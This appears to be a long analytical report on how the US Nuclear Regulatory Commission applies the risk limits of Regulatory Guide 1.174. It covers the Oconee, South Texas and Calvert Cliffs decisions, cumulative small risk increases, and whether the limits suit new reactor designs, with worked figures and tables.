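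A group of owners of plants designed by Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, asked for longer outage times. An outage time, also called a completion time, is how long equipment may stay out of service before the operators must take further action, such as shutting down the reactor. NRC staff reviewed the requests in three tiers. First, they examined how much risk the longer outage time would add. Second, they examined whether the licensee would avoid dangerous combinations, such as servicing a pump while its backup was also out. Third, before approving a longer outage time, they required the licensee to commit in its technical specifications to a programme for checking the risk of the plant's actual condition whenever equipment was out.

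### Five decisions and their figures

The table covers three decisions at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, one at South Texas, and one at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. All frequencies are per reactor-year. Oconee's totals for the fire decisions include only fires and accidents that start inside the plant.

| Decision | Base CDF | ΔCDF | Base LERF | ΔLERF | Region | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
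| Oconee, 2004: rely on one system for cooling after a tornado | 2.2×10⁻⁵ from tornadoes alone | About zero, probably a slight increase | No figure | No figure | None assigned | Withdrawn |
| Oconee, 2010: new fire protection programme | 8×10⁻⁵ | −3×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁶ | −1×10⁻⁶ (Unit 3: −3×10⁻⁷) | Decrease | Approved |
| Oconee, 2013: finish a promised safety system late | 8×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ (Unit 3: 7×10⁻⁷) | I | Refused |
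| Calvert Cliffs, 2016: later changes to fire protection without NRC approval | No condition | Below 10⁻⁷ for each change | No condition | Below 10⁻⁸ for each change | III | Approved |
| South Texas, 2017: account for debris in the emergency cooling water | No total required | Below 10⁻⁶ | No total required | Below 10⁻⁷ | III | Approved |

### South Texas and the clogged strainers

If a large pipe breaks inside the containment, the escaping water can tear insulation off nearby pipes and equipment. The water collects in a sump at the bottom of the building, and emergency pumps draw it through strainers and return it to the core. Loose insulation fibres can clog the strainers, and some can pass through and block the flow of water around the fuel. The NRC identified this problem in 1996, and in 2004 it asked the owners of pressurized water reactors to check their plants.

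South Texas installed strainers of 1,880 square feet, but its owner still could not show by traditional analysis that cooling would continue after every pipe break. Removing insulation was one remedy, but Billings, Kaspar and Kee argued in *Generic Safety Issue 191* that the safety benefit did not justify the radiation dose to workers.

In June 2013 the owner asked for exemptions instead. According to NRC's *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), the owner divided the possible breaks into two groups. If a break would send no more fine debris to the sump than the strainers had handled in acceptable tests, the owner used the traditional analysis. If a break would send more, the owner assumed that cooling would fail and estimated how often such breaks would happen. It also assumed failure for every break wider than 16 inches in a hot leg, a pipe that carries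 heated water away from the reactor, although its own analysis showed that some of those breaks would not stop the cooling.

This method avoids much of the uncertainty about how fibres behave. Large pipe breaks are rare, and if the total frequency of the doubtful ones is below 10⁻⁶, engineers don't need to know what fraction of them would cause core damage. The answer then depends mainly on how well engineers can estimate the frequency of large breaks.

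The NRC granted the exemptions in July 2017 and called the added risk very small. An account of the project in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) placed the result in Region III. The staff also concluded that the plant kept its defense in depth and safety margins, and that the owner would monitor performance. The traditional analysis still applies to all other breaks. The approval also changed the technical specifications to give the owner up to 90 days to deal with a debris problem.

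The owner needed the exemptions because the NRC had interpreted its cooling rules as requiring a deterministic calculation. That requirement applied even if the increase in risk was small. To get the exemptions, the owner had to show that the calculation was unnecessary to achieve the rules' purpose, and its main evidence was the risk estimate.

### Oconee and the tornado request

In 2002 Duke Energy, which runs Oconee, asked to change how the plant would cool its reactors after a tornado. The plant's licensing basis relied on several ways of supplying water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactors. These included a protected pump with a 37-day supply of water in buried pipes, the emergency pumps of the undamaged units, and a separate building called the standby shutdown facility. Duke wanted to rely on the standby facility alone, after strengthening the walls of rooms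 its pipes and cables passed through.

NRC inspectors had just documented several weaknesses in the existing arrangements. For example, a tornado could cut power to instruments the operators needed, and debris could block the way to a valve that someone had to close by hand. These findings and some changes in the model raised the estimated CDF from tornadoes from 1.4×10⁻⁵ to 2.2×10⁻⁵. The rise of 8×10⁻⁶ came from learning more about the plant rather than altering it, but it is close to the largest increase the NRC would normally consider in a request.

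NRC's *Evaluation of a Request to Change the Licensing Basis for Tornado Mitigation* (2004) described Duke's proposal as roughly risk-neutral. The staff thought Duke's analysis was too favourable because it did not make up for the newly found weaknesses, and they expected a slight increase in risk. They still accepted that the change met the guide's risk criteria.

The proposal failed on engineering grounds:

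- The plant would lose backup and variety, since one system would replace several.
- The staff considered the standby facility relatively unreliable, and the technical specifications let it be out of service for 45 days. The NRC had allowed so long mainly because other ways of cooling were available.
- The facility could run for only 72 hours, and Duke had not shown how cooling would continue after that.
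- Its pumps for adding water to the reactor delivered only 29 gallons a minute, barely enough to cool the seals of the main pumps and keep the plant stable.

Duke also planned to send operators to the facility whenever a tornado warning was in effect. The staff objected that a tornado might already have hit the plant by the time the warning came, and the operators might then be unable to reach the facility.

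Duke withdrew the request in September 2004, mainly because the work on the plant would cost more than expected. The staff sent Duke their evaluation anyway.

### Oconee's new fire programme

Fires are a large part of the risk at many plants because one fire can disable several safety systems. In 2004 the NRC began to let licensees replace its older fire rules with NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard. Under this standard, a licensee can use fire models and a fire PRA to show that the plant is safe enough without following every older requirement. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection for Existing Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2020), a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 1.205, describes a way to make this change that the staff accept.

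Oconee was one of the first plants to apply. Duke found more than 200 places where its three reactors did not comply with the older rules, and it wanted to leave most of them as they were. To compensate, it offered to build a protected service water system, which would supply water and power to all three reactors if a fire destroyed the electrical equipment in their shared turbine building.

The figures below are for Units 1 and 2 and come from the NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3, Denial of Amendment Request* (2013), which reviews the earlier approval.

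| Part of the package | ΔCDF | ΔLERF |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the non-compliant features in place | 6×10⁻⁶ | 6×10⁻⁷ |
| Building the new water system | −4×10⁻⁵ | −2×10⁻⁶ |
| Both together, as rounded by the NRC | −3×10⁻⁵ | −1×10⁻⁶ |

Both increases in the first row are in Region II. If Duke had asked only to keep the non-compliant features, it would have had to show that the plant's total CDF was below 10⁻⁴. That would have been difficult because the reported total of 8×10⁻⁵ left out earthquakes, tornadoes and floods from outside the plant. The total probably also assumed that the new water system was working, since Duke's fire model included it. Without that system, the total would have been about 1.2×10⁻⁴, and the NRC would not have considered the request. Duke's actual request included the system, so the net change was a decrease and Duke did not need to establish the total.

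The package also allowed the staff to approve the programme despite known flaws in the PRA. They had found many problems with the way Duke added fires to its model, and some older findings were still unresolved. They stopped their review once they judged that fixing the flaws would not turn the large decrease in risk into an increase. They based this mainly on the new system's design rather than the precise figures. The system was simple, had its own power and water supply, and would mostly be in a separate building from which a fire could not spread to the rest of the plant.

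This was a reasonable use of an imperfect model, because the estimated reduction was more than six times the increase. But the whole approval depended on one system that did not yet exist. The NRC approved the programme in December 2010 and required Duke, as a licence condition, to finish the system by the beginning of 2013. Until then, Duke had to keep temporary fire precautions in place.

### The refusal at Oconee

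In July 2012 Duke asked to finish the water system at the end of 2014 instead. In November it told the NRC that the work had fallen further behind and would take until the end of 2015.

Duke did not submit a risk analysis with this request, but the staff applied Regulatory Guide 1.174 anyway. The 2010 approval had relied on the new system reducing risk, and the plant would go without that reduction during the delay. The staff therefore reversed the sign of the earlier estimate and treated the delay as an increase of 4×10⁻⁵ in CDF. This is four times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider at any plant, and 40 times the limit for a plant whose total is above the guideline. ΔLERF was also in Region I for two of the reactors. It was in Region II for Unit 3, but the request still failed on CDF. The NRC refused the request in January 2013.

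The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Approving the delay would not have changed the physical plant, so compared with the plant as it stood, the delay added no risk. The NRC measured the increase from the plant that the licence required, which had a working water system. This seems right, because otherwise a licensee could win approval for an increase in risk by promising a larger reduction, fail to deliver the reduction, and then argue that more delay changed nothing.

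The amounts were also significant in absolute terms. Three more years without the system would have raised each reactor's chance of core damage by up to 1.2×10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 8,000. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because part of the system might have worked earlier, or higher, because the estimate counted only fires.

Refusing the request did not reduce the risk, because the system was still unfinished. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Denies Oconee Fire Reg Extension, But What Will It Do Now?*, a critic's account, raised this problem in its title. The NRC dealt with it through a separate legal order. According to WGOG's local news report *Oconee Nuclear meets new fire protection standards*, inspectors checked milestones from 2013 onwards and eventually confirmed that Duke had completed the system and met the order's requirements. The NRC can use the guide to decide whether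 to permit an increase in risk, but the guide offers no remedy when the plant already has the risk and the licensee has missed its deadline.

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the NRC, made a broader complaint in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, an April 2013 handout. He cited a GAO list of 47 reactors moving to NFPA 805 and argued that they complied with neither the old fire rules nor the new ones. He wrote that the NRC formally analyzed the risk when Duke asked for more time, but not before tolerating existing violations elsewhere. Oconee partly supports this criticism, because the NRC used its discretion not to enforce the fire rules there for more than five years before the 2010 approval, while Duke prepared its application. The guide applies to requests for change, so a plant can carry a similar amount of risk from old violations without anyone comparing that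 risk with its charts.

### Changes that licensees approve themselves

A licensee with an approved NFPA 805 programme can make some later changes to its fire protection without NRC approval. The NRC's *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2016) sets the conditions for that plant. A change may go ahead if it clearly lowers risk, or if it raises CDF by less than 10⁻⁷ and LERF by less than 10⁻⁸. In either case, the change must preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and the licensee must use risk methods acceptable to the NRC. A larger increase normally needs NRC approval.

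These limits are a tenth of the upper limits of Region III. They apply only to added risk, regardless of the plant's total risk. The licence barred the owner from using them until it had finished a list of modifications, due by April 2018. Until then, it could make only changes with no more than a minimal effect on risk. That restriction avoids the problem at Oconee, where a calculation relied on equipment that had not yet been built.

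The limits are firm here because the blurred boundaries exist to leave room for the NRC's discretion, and a licensee has none. An NRC reviewer can consider what the model leaves out and decide that a change's benefits justify an increase slightly over a limit. A licensee that did the same would be judging its own case, since it owns the model, chooses many of the assumptions, and saves money if the change goes ahead. With approximate limits, it could nearly always find an argument for a change whose risk increase was slightly too high.

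Callan put the resolution of PRA models at about 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit at Calvert Cliffs, and a firm limit does not make them more accurate. But the limit is low enough to allow for this. Even if the true increase were ten times the calculated one, it would be no larger than 10⁻⁶, which the NRC would consider at almost any plant.

### Why yearly averages mislead for temporary conditions

The charts in Regulatory Guide 1.174 use frequencies averaged over a year. In the Oconee refusal, the NRC explained that the guidelines may need adjustment for a change that lasts less than a year. It applied them unadjusted to Duke's request because the delay would last more than a year.

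Suppose a plant has a base CDF of 5×10⁻⁵, and taking one generator out for repair raises it to 1.05×10⁻³ while the work lasts. The repair takes 3.65 days, which is a hundredth of a year. The extra chance of core damage during the repair is:

(1.05×10⁻³ − 5×10⁻⁵) × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

If the plant needs this repair only once in ten years, the average increase in CDF is 10⁻⁶ per year, which is on the boundary between Regions II and III. The average doesn't show that core damage is 21 times as likely as usual during those few days. It is also lower the less often the repair happens, although the danger during each repair is the same.

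Callan recommended in December 1997 that the NRC leave limits for temporary changes to a possible later revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174. Regulatory Guide 1.177 limits the probability added by a single equipment outage to 10⁻⁶ for core damage and 10⁻⁷ for a large early release, twice the values in its 1998 edition. A licensee that wants a permanently longer outage time has to meet these limits as well as the yearly ones. The repair in the example would exceed the core damage limit by a factor of ten. To meet it, the crew would have to finish in about nine hours or lower the risk during the work, for instance with a portable generator.

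Some requests cover only one particular period. In July 2022 the NRC temporarily extended the time that Oconee could run with a required service water pump out of action, as NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2022) records. Duke had applied about ten months earlier. A review that long can't help a crew that finds an unexpected fault halfway through a repair, which is one reason licensees want to calculate outage times themselves.

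### Outage times and test intervals that licensees calculate

Many technical specifications allow equipment to be out of service for a fixed time, such as 72 hours, whatever else is happening at the plant. Under a risk-informed completion time programme, the licensee instead calculates the allowed time based on which equipment is out of service. The NRC approves the programme and the method once, and does not review each calculation.

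The method comes from industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed. The repair may continue until the extra probability of core damage reaches 10⁻⁵ or the extra probability of a large early release reaches 10⁻⁶, but never for more than 30 days. The licensee must also act to control the risk once it expects the repair to add more than a tenth of either amount, and it may not deliberately put the plant into a condition where CDF is 10⁻³ per year or higher.

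For example, if a pump that is out of service raises CDF by 2×10⁻⁴ per year, the calculation is:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (2×10⁻⁴ per year) = 0.05 years, or about 18 days

If a second pump fails ten days into the repair and the combined increase becomes 8×10⁻⁴, the remaining eight days shrink to about two, because the plant is now using up the allowance four times as fast. A fixed time limit for the first pump would not shorten when the second failed. The limit of 10⁻⁵ is ten times the one in Regulatory Guide 1.177 for a fixed outage time, so the licensee is allowed more added risk in exchange for tracking it. The benefit depends on whether the model correctly represents unusual combinations of failed equipment, for which there is the least operating experience.

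A similar programme covers how often the crew tests equipment. The licensee moves the test intervals out of its technical specifications and changes them itself, using an NRC-approved method that applies the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174. Longer intervals raise risk because a fault in idle equipment can stay hidden until the next test. On average, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for half the interval.

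Take a valve that develops a hidden fault once in 100 years. With a test every three months, it is out of action for this reason about 0.125 percent of the time. With a test every six months, the figure is 0.25 percent. If the plant would suffer core damage without this valve in accidents that occur with a frequency of 4×10⁻⁴ per year, then:

ΔCDF = 4×10⁻⁴ × 0.00125 = 5×10⁻⁷

The estimated increase is within Region III. The estimate assumes the rate of faults stays the same when the crew tests less often. If regular tests also keep the valve from sticking, the true increase is larger, and the licensee would learn this only from the valve's later performance.

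### The same numbers for inspection findings

The NRC uses a related scale to grade the safety problems its inspectors find. The staff estimate how much a licensee's failure raised risk and give the finding a colour. For CDF, green means an increase below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means more than 10⁻⁴. The limits for LERF are ten times lower. More serious findings lead to more inspections.

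The boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ match those in Regulatory Guide 1.174, but the consequences differ. The NRC will consider a request to add 5×10⁻⁶ to CDF if the plant's total CDF is low enough, but a licensee that adds the same amount by neglecting a pump gets a white finding. The grade does not depend on the plant's total risk, which is sensible for a scale meant to measure how badly the licensee performed.

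These grades can depend heavily on estimates of what people will do. In one letter about a loss of shutdown cooling, the NRC estimated the chance that operators would fail to restore cooling and then fail to replace the water that boiled away. The most influential input was the minimum that NRC guidance sets for the chance of several human errors together, which is one in a million. The LERF result depended most on when people nearby would start to evacuate.

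### How often requests succeed

The NRC does not appear to publish how often licensees use Regulatory Guide 1.174 or how often their requests fail. Lochbaum's figure of 47 reactors shows the rough scale of one programme in 2013, but it is a count of plants that were changing their fire protection, not of decisions under the guide.

Without a count, nobody can say whether the guide is a demanding test or one that almost every applicant passes. A low refusal rate would not settle the question, because licensees can read the limits before they apply and have little reason to submit a change that is plainly in Region I. They may also shrink a request after staff questions, or withdraw it as Duke did in 2004, and a list of refusals would include neither. A useful count would have to include the size of each original request, the changes made during the review, and the final ΔCDF and ΔLERF.

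The decisions described here are too few to fill that gap, and most of them come from one site. In one, the NRC refused a request because the added risk was too large. In another, its staff found a nearly risk-neutral request unacceptable for other reasons. None of the decisions is a straightforward approval in Region II. At Oconee, the NRC approved increases of that size only as part of a package that was supposed to reduce the plant's overall risk.

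## Can many small increases add up to a large one?

Many small increases can add up to a large one. A change that adds 9×10⁻⁷ per year to a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is in Region III, where the licensee doesn't have to calculate the plant's total risk. Twenty such changes add 1.8×10⁻⁵ per year, almost twice the largest increase that the NRC would normally consider in one request. If licensees made twenty such changes at each of 100 reactors, the fleet would average about one additional core damage accident every 550 years.

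How a licensee divides up its requests also matters. Ten changes that each raise CDF by 9×10⁻⁷ add 9×10⁻⁶ if submitted together. That is in Region II, so the licensee must show that the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. If it submits them one at a time, each is in Region III and it doesn't have to show this. A plant with a base CDF of 1.2×10⁻⁴ could therefore have the ten changes rejected as a package but approved individually.

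Adding up the individual risk increases can understate their combined effect. Suppose an event that happens once in 100 years leads to core damage only if two pumps both fail, and each pump independently fails 1 percent of the time. The licensee asks to test one pump less often, which raises its failure probability to 1.5 percent, and later asks to make the same change for the other.

| Pumps tested less often | Chance that both fail | CDF from this event | Increase from the start |
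|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁶ | None |
| One | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Both | 2.25×10⁻⁴ | 2.25×10⁻⁶ | 1.25×10⁻⁶ |

Either change alone would be in Region III, but the two together are in Region II. The licensee's PRA gives an increase of 7.5×10⁻⁷ for the second change if it already includes the first, but only 5×10⁻⁷ if it doesn't. In that case, a fifth of the combined increase doesn't appear in any request.

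### How licensees report earlier changes

When the commissioners accepted very small increases in 1998, they required licensees to track the cumulative effect and NRC staff to monitor it. In the current guide, the NRC wants a licensee's PRA to reflect all previous changes to the licensing basis. Each new request should include every change that the licensee has submitted for NRC review but not yet added to the base PRA. For each change, the licensee gives the calculated change in CDF and LERF, the equipment and procedures affected, any protective measures it promised, and a summary of what monitoring has found. It also repeats any qualitative arguments it made, because a PRA can't easily represent some of the ways changes interact.

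This list omits changes that licensees make without asking the NRC. The next update of the base PRA should still include them, since the model has to match the plant as built and operated.

A licensee should also discuss the trend in the plant's risk when the risk figures approach or slightly exceed a limit. That helps with changes of 9×10⁻⁷, which are close to the boundary of Region III. It helps less with a long series of changes of 3×10⁻⁷, because none is large enough on its own to prompt the discussion.

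In its 2017 comments, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked the NRC to remove the words "Track Cumulative Changes" from the draft chart for LERF. The NRC did so but kept the instructions on tracking in the text. NEI also complained that the guide was vague where it invited licensees to list past changes that had reduced risk. The NRC left that passage unchanged because it had caused no problems with applications.

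### Combining and splitting requests

The NRC's conditions for packages of changes apply when any change in the package raises risk. One condition is that a package can't increase the risk from likely events in exchange for reducing the risk from unlikely ones. If every change lowers risk, a qualitative argument may be enough. The NRC also expects a package to bring safety benefits, such as making the plant simpler to run.

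A licensee that later wants to modify one part of an approved package must also examine whether the whole package would still be acceptable. Without this rule, a licensee could win approval for a risk increase by pairing it with a new safety system, then weaken that system through a separate request that looked small.

These rules apply only when the licensee chooses to combine its changes. They don't specify when it must do so, and a licensee can avoid them by submitting related changes one by one. NRC reviewers would still see the earlier changes in the list that comes with each request, and they may ask about the combined effect. But once the licensee has updated its PRA, the earlier changes are no longer listed.

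### The cumulative limit that the staff wanted

In his December 1997 recommendation, Callan gave no number for the cumulative guideline he wanted. The draft guide's fourth principle at that time required both the increases "and their cumulative effect" to be small.

The NRC does not seem to have adopted a cumulative limit for Regulatory Guide 1.174. Hoyle's memorandum recording the commissioners' decision does not mention one, and the 2018 revision has no limit on the sum of past increases. The fourth principle no longer mentions the cumulative effect, although the NRC still asks decision makers to consider it. Guides for particular programmes could contain their own cumulative limits.

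A limit of this kind would be easy to write but harder to enforce. The NRC could cap the sum of a plant's increases at 10⁻⁵, the most it would normally let one request add. A licensee whose changes each added 9×10⁻⁷ could then make at most eleven. To enforce the cap, the NRC would have to choose a starting date and decide whether later safety improvements allow further increases. It would also have to keep comparing the plant with its earlier state, while the licensee's risk model of both kept changing.

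### How a PRA update absorbs past increases

Suppose a plant has a base CDF of 6×10⁻⁵ and makes ten changes that each add 9×10⁻⁷. When the licensee updates its PRA, base CDF becomes 6.9×10⁻⁵. The NRC measures the next increase from that new base and counts the earlier ones only as part of the total. This is appropriate because base risk is supposed to describe the current plant, but past increases then restrict a licensee only where the NRC checks the total.

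In Region II, it does. If the same plant instead makes changes that each add 9×10⁻⁶, four of them take its CDF to 9.6×10⁻⁵. A fifth would take it to 1.05×10⁻⁴, and whether the NRC would consider that change depends on whether the limit applies to the CDF before or after it. Either way, the NRC would not consider a sixth.

In Region III, a plant's total risk doesn't prevent the NRC from considering a change. If each change added 9×10⁻⁷, the plant's CDF would pass 10⁻⁴ at the 45th change, and the NRC would still consider the 46th, though it might ask about reducing the plant's base risk. Few plants are likely to make 45 changes of nearly the maximum size. But a plant that starts at 9.5×10⁻⁵ would pass 10⁻⁴ at the sixth.

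An update also brings in new data and methods, which can hide the effect of past changes. Suppose the update that adds 9×10⁻⁶ for the ten approved changes also includes new figures for pump failures, which lower CDF by 2×10⁻⁵. The plant's base CDF falls from 6×10⁻⁵ to 4.9×10⁻⁵. If the pumps have become more reliable, the plant is safer than it was and the licensee has gained some room for further changes. If the old figures were simply too pessimistic, the plant's CDF was really 4×10⁻⁵, and the changes raised it to 4.9×10⁻⁵ even though the reported CDF fell.

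The licensee can separate the two effects by running the updated model twice, once with the past changes and once without them. The difference between the two results is the cumulative increase under a single set of assumptions.

### Did plants become riskier?

Calculated CDFs have fallen a long way since the early 1990s, when plant owners completed 74 PRAs covering 106 reactors at the NRC's request. Markley (2001), in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, forwarded an industry study of the trend to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In the study, the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organisation, estimated that average CDF from accidents starting inside the plant fell by nearly a factor of three between 1992 and 2000. Average CDF fell fastest just after owners finished the PRAs and fixed the weaknesses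 they had found, before Regulatory Guide 1.174 existed. The institute could not produce a similar trend for LERF because the owners had not reported it directly, and wrote only that people generally agreed LERF was steady or falling.

NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that average core damage frequency has fallen by a factor of ten since the early 1990s. Both organisations attribute part of the fall to better models or a better understanding of risk, but neither estimates how much.

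NEI did try to remove the effect of changing models. It ran the NRC's risk models for six common plant types twice each, once with current data on equipment failures and the events that start accidents, and once with NRC data from before the risk-informed programmes. The first three plants in the table are pressurized water reactors and the others are boiling water reactors. The last column, which is not part of NEI's study, shows how many changes of 9×10⁻⁷ would cancel the improvement.

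| Plant type | CDF with older data | CDF with current data | Improvement | Changes needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse four-loop | 9.8×10⁻⁵ | 1.45×10⁻⁵ | 6.8 times | 93 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7.46×10⁻⁵ | 2.12×10⁻⁵ | 3.5 times | 60 |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.58×10⁻⁵ | 1.28×10⁻⁵ | 5.1 times | 59 |
| General Electric BWR 4 | 1.27×10⁻⁵ | 4.72×10⁻⁶ | 2.7 times | 9 |
| General Electric BWR 5 | 1.26×10⁻⁵ | 4.01×10⁻⁶ | 3.1 times | 10 |
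| General Electric BWR 6 | 4.55×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 4.6 times | 40 |

The average improvement is a factor of 4.3, and revised models can't explain it because only the data changed. NEI left out improvements to hardware and procedures, which would have made the difference larger, so the rest of the tenfold fall can't be attributed to revised models alone. The study is good evidence that these plants became safer, although it comes from an industry body and covers only six plants. It is weaker evidence for NEI's claim that risk-informed regulation was the cause, because comparing two periods can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of everything else that changed.

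NEI found that equipment now spends slightly more time out of service for tests and maintenance, mainly because risk-informed programmes allow longer outages and more repairs while the reactor is running. This increased risk, but more reliable equipment outweighed it, and the two effects together reduced CDF by a factor of 1.9. At the two boiling water reactors with the lowest CDFs, however, the improvement is so small that about ten near-limit changes would cancel it.

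NEI also reports on the plants that adopted the newer fire protection standard, about half the fleet. Some of these plants showed an increase in risk within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174, while about half of them showed a net reduction. Across all of them, risk was roughly 50 percent lower. But NEI compared these plants with hypothetical ones that followed the older fire rules, so its figures don't show how much the real plants improved. In a combined total, a large reduction at one plant can also offset increases at several others, even though people who live near those others still face the added risk.

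### Gaps in the evidence

In his slides *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, Thaggard, the head of the NRC's risk analysis division, agrees that average CDF has fallen a lot but is more cautious about what this means. The fall covers only accidents that start inside the plant, and earthquakes and other external hazards can add significantly to the total. Safety also improved less after 2000 than in the 1990s. Of 51 measures the division examined, eight clearly improved, 32 showed no trend and one got worse. The one that got worse was the time needed to restore power from the grid, and a longer blackout gives the crew less chance of preventing core damage.

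Progress was slower after 2000, when the guide was used most, but this is weak evidence against the guide. Owners had probably made the cheapest and most effective fixes first. Some large improvements also came later. NEI (2026) credits the portable pumps and generators of the industry's FLEX programme with roughly halving CDF.

Some support comes from outside the NRC and the industry's trade bodies. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimated CDF from precursors, events in which a plant went part of the way towards core damage. They studied mainly second-generation Western reactors, the type that makes up most of the American fleet. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent CDF similar to the figures from PRAs. The check is only partly independent, because their method uses some elements of PRA and one of the four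 researchers worked at a nuclear plant.

Operating records support the same conclusion. The NRC reports that the average number of significant reactor events per year has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years. Another NRC document describes how the agency has also counted the events that can start accidents and weighted them by risk, to catch bad trends across the industry early. But neither record could reveal the cumulative increase at a single plant, because even twenty changes of 9×10⁻⁷ per year each would cause only one extra core damage accident in about 55,000 reactor-years.

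### Criticism and the industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute said some people had questioned whether plants were giving up safety to perform better economically. It replied that the opposite was true, because CDF had fallen while plants produced more electricity and unplanned shutdowns had dropped by more than three quarters. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that plants became more dangerous overall, since each unplanned shutdown is a possible start to an accident. But it doesn't show how much lower CDF would be if the NRC had approved no risk increases.

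Critics also wanted the results of each plant's PRA made public. Markley noted that the industry's letter and study did not seem to address this request well. Applications to the NRC are normally public, apart from proprietary material, so an outsider can add up the calculated increases for one plant. But without the PRA model, they can't tell whether the changes make each other worse, or whether a lower base CDF comes from a safer plant or from new assumptions.

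The calculated trend also leaves out violations like those Lochbaum criticised because, as NEI explains, a PRA assumes that the plant fully complies with the regulations and its licensing basis. The industry can answer that NRC inspectors grade violations separately, and that none of their findings in 2019 was more serious than green, which for CDF means an increase below 10⁻⁶. But several green findings at one plant can add up in the same way as small approved changes.

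## Do the guidelines suit new reactor designs?

The NRC wrote the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 for the reactors running in the 1990s. The limits suit newer designs less well. Some have such a low calculated core damage frequency (CDF) that a permitted increase can make it many times higher. Others have no core that could be damaged in the sense the guide uses.

### A tenfold increase that counts as very small

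Suppose a new plant has a base CDF of 10⁻⁷ and its owner proposes a change that adds 9×10⁻⁷. Core damage would become ten times as frequent, but the increase would still be in Region III. After ten such changes, the CDF would be 9.1×10⁻⁶, 91 times its starting value.

That would bring the plant roughly level with the existing fleet. *White Paper on Options for Risk Metrics for New Reactors* (Dube, 2009) compared seven new designs with operating plants for the NRC staff. All seven were light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, like the existing American fleet. Counting only accidents that start inside the plant, the average CDF was 8×10⁻⁶ for operating boiling water reactors and 2×10⁻⁵ for operating pressurized water reactors. The estimates for the new designs were 10 to 1,000 times lower.

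The colours that the NRC gives to inspection findings have the same problem, because they also depend on fixed amounts of added risk. Dube imagined a failed valve that makes core damage five times as likely and goes unnoticed for 72 days, a fifth of a year. The added probability of core damage depends on the plant:

- At an existing plant with a CDF of 2×10⁻⁵, it is 4 × 2×10⁻⁵ × 0.2 = 1.6×10⁻⁵, a yellow finding.
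- At a new plant with a CDF of 5×10⁻⁷, it is 4 × 5×10⁻⁷ × 0.2 = 4×10⁻⁷, a green finding.

The valve at the new plant would have to stay broken for about half a year to approach a white finding. Dube also noted that one of the NRC's performance indicators could often stay green at a new reactor even if part of a safety system never worked.

### Stricter limits for safer plants?

The NRC had said in the 1980s that it expected new designs to be safer. When it certified one of them, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, in 1997, it added that exemptions should not significantly erode the improvement. In NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010), the staff warned that the existing guidance might allow such erosion, and gave the commissioners three options:

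1. Keep the guidance as it was.
2. Work out changes that would prevent a significant loss of safety over a new plant's life.
3. Set lower numerical limits for new reactors.

The staff recommended the second option, with the support of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. They saw that lower limits could backfire, because a company that paid for a safer reactor would have less freedom to run it than the owner of an old one. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it was too early to choose, but said the public should benefit from safer designs through stricter limits.

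The industry wanted to keep the same limits for new reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009) argued that different limits would penalise plants for being safe. They would also confuse the public where an old and a new reactor shared a site, because similar findings would get different grades. Analysts using a PRA already struggle to resolve small differences in risk, and much lower limits would require them to resolve even smaller ones. The institute rejected the idea that owners would use up the whole margin. According to its paper, the NRC had rarely approved changes above the "very small" band even at existing plants, and had often limited or refused changes on other grounds when the risk figures were acceptable.

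At an NRC briefing in October 2010, a speaker pointed out that certain boiling water reactors already had CDFs in the low 10⁻⁶ range, overlapping with some new designs, and said that nobody had seen their safety margins degrade. This is useful evidence, but we can infer little from it about a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷, where a permitted change is much larger relative to the existing CDF.

### The commissioners' first decision

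The five commissioners split, according to the NRC's voting record. Only George Apostolakis, by then a commissioner, approved the staff's recommendation in full, though he wanted more detail before the staff carried it out. Kristine Svinicki wrote that new reactors should not face a lower risk threshold and that regulating a safer fleet was "a problem worth having". William Ostendorff noted that companies had applied for licences assuming the NRC would treat new and old reactors alike.

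William Magwood doubted that owners would have any reason to make their plants less safe, because many features that reduce risk also reduce costs. He underrated the incentive behind most risk-informed requests, which is to save money on testing and repairs. But he also asked whether the NRC should resist a change that still leaves a plant far safer than existing ones, and the staff had no clear answer.

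Gregory Jaczko, the chairman, supported the staff's aims. He also suggested that if the other risks people face have fallen, the accident frequencies derived from the safety goals may need to fall too, for both old and new reactors.

Apostolakis and Magwood also warned that the low estimates might rise, because they left out site-specific hazards such as earthquakes and tornadoes and no American company had yet built one of these plants. Including those hazards could make the same change a much smaller proportional increase. If earthquakes add 2×10⁻⁶ to the plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷, its base CDF becomes 2.1×10⁻⁶, and the change of 9×10⁻⁷ raises it by 43 percent instead of tenfold.

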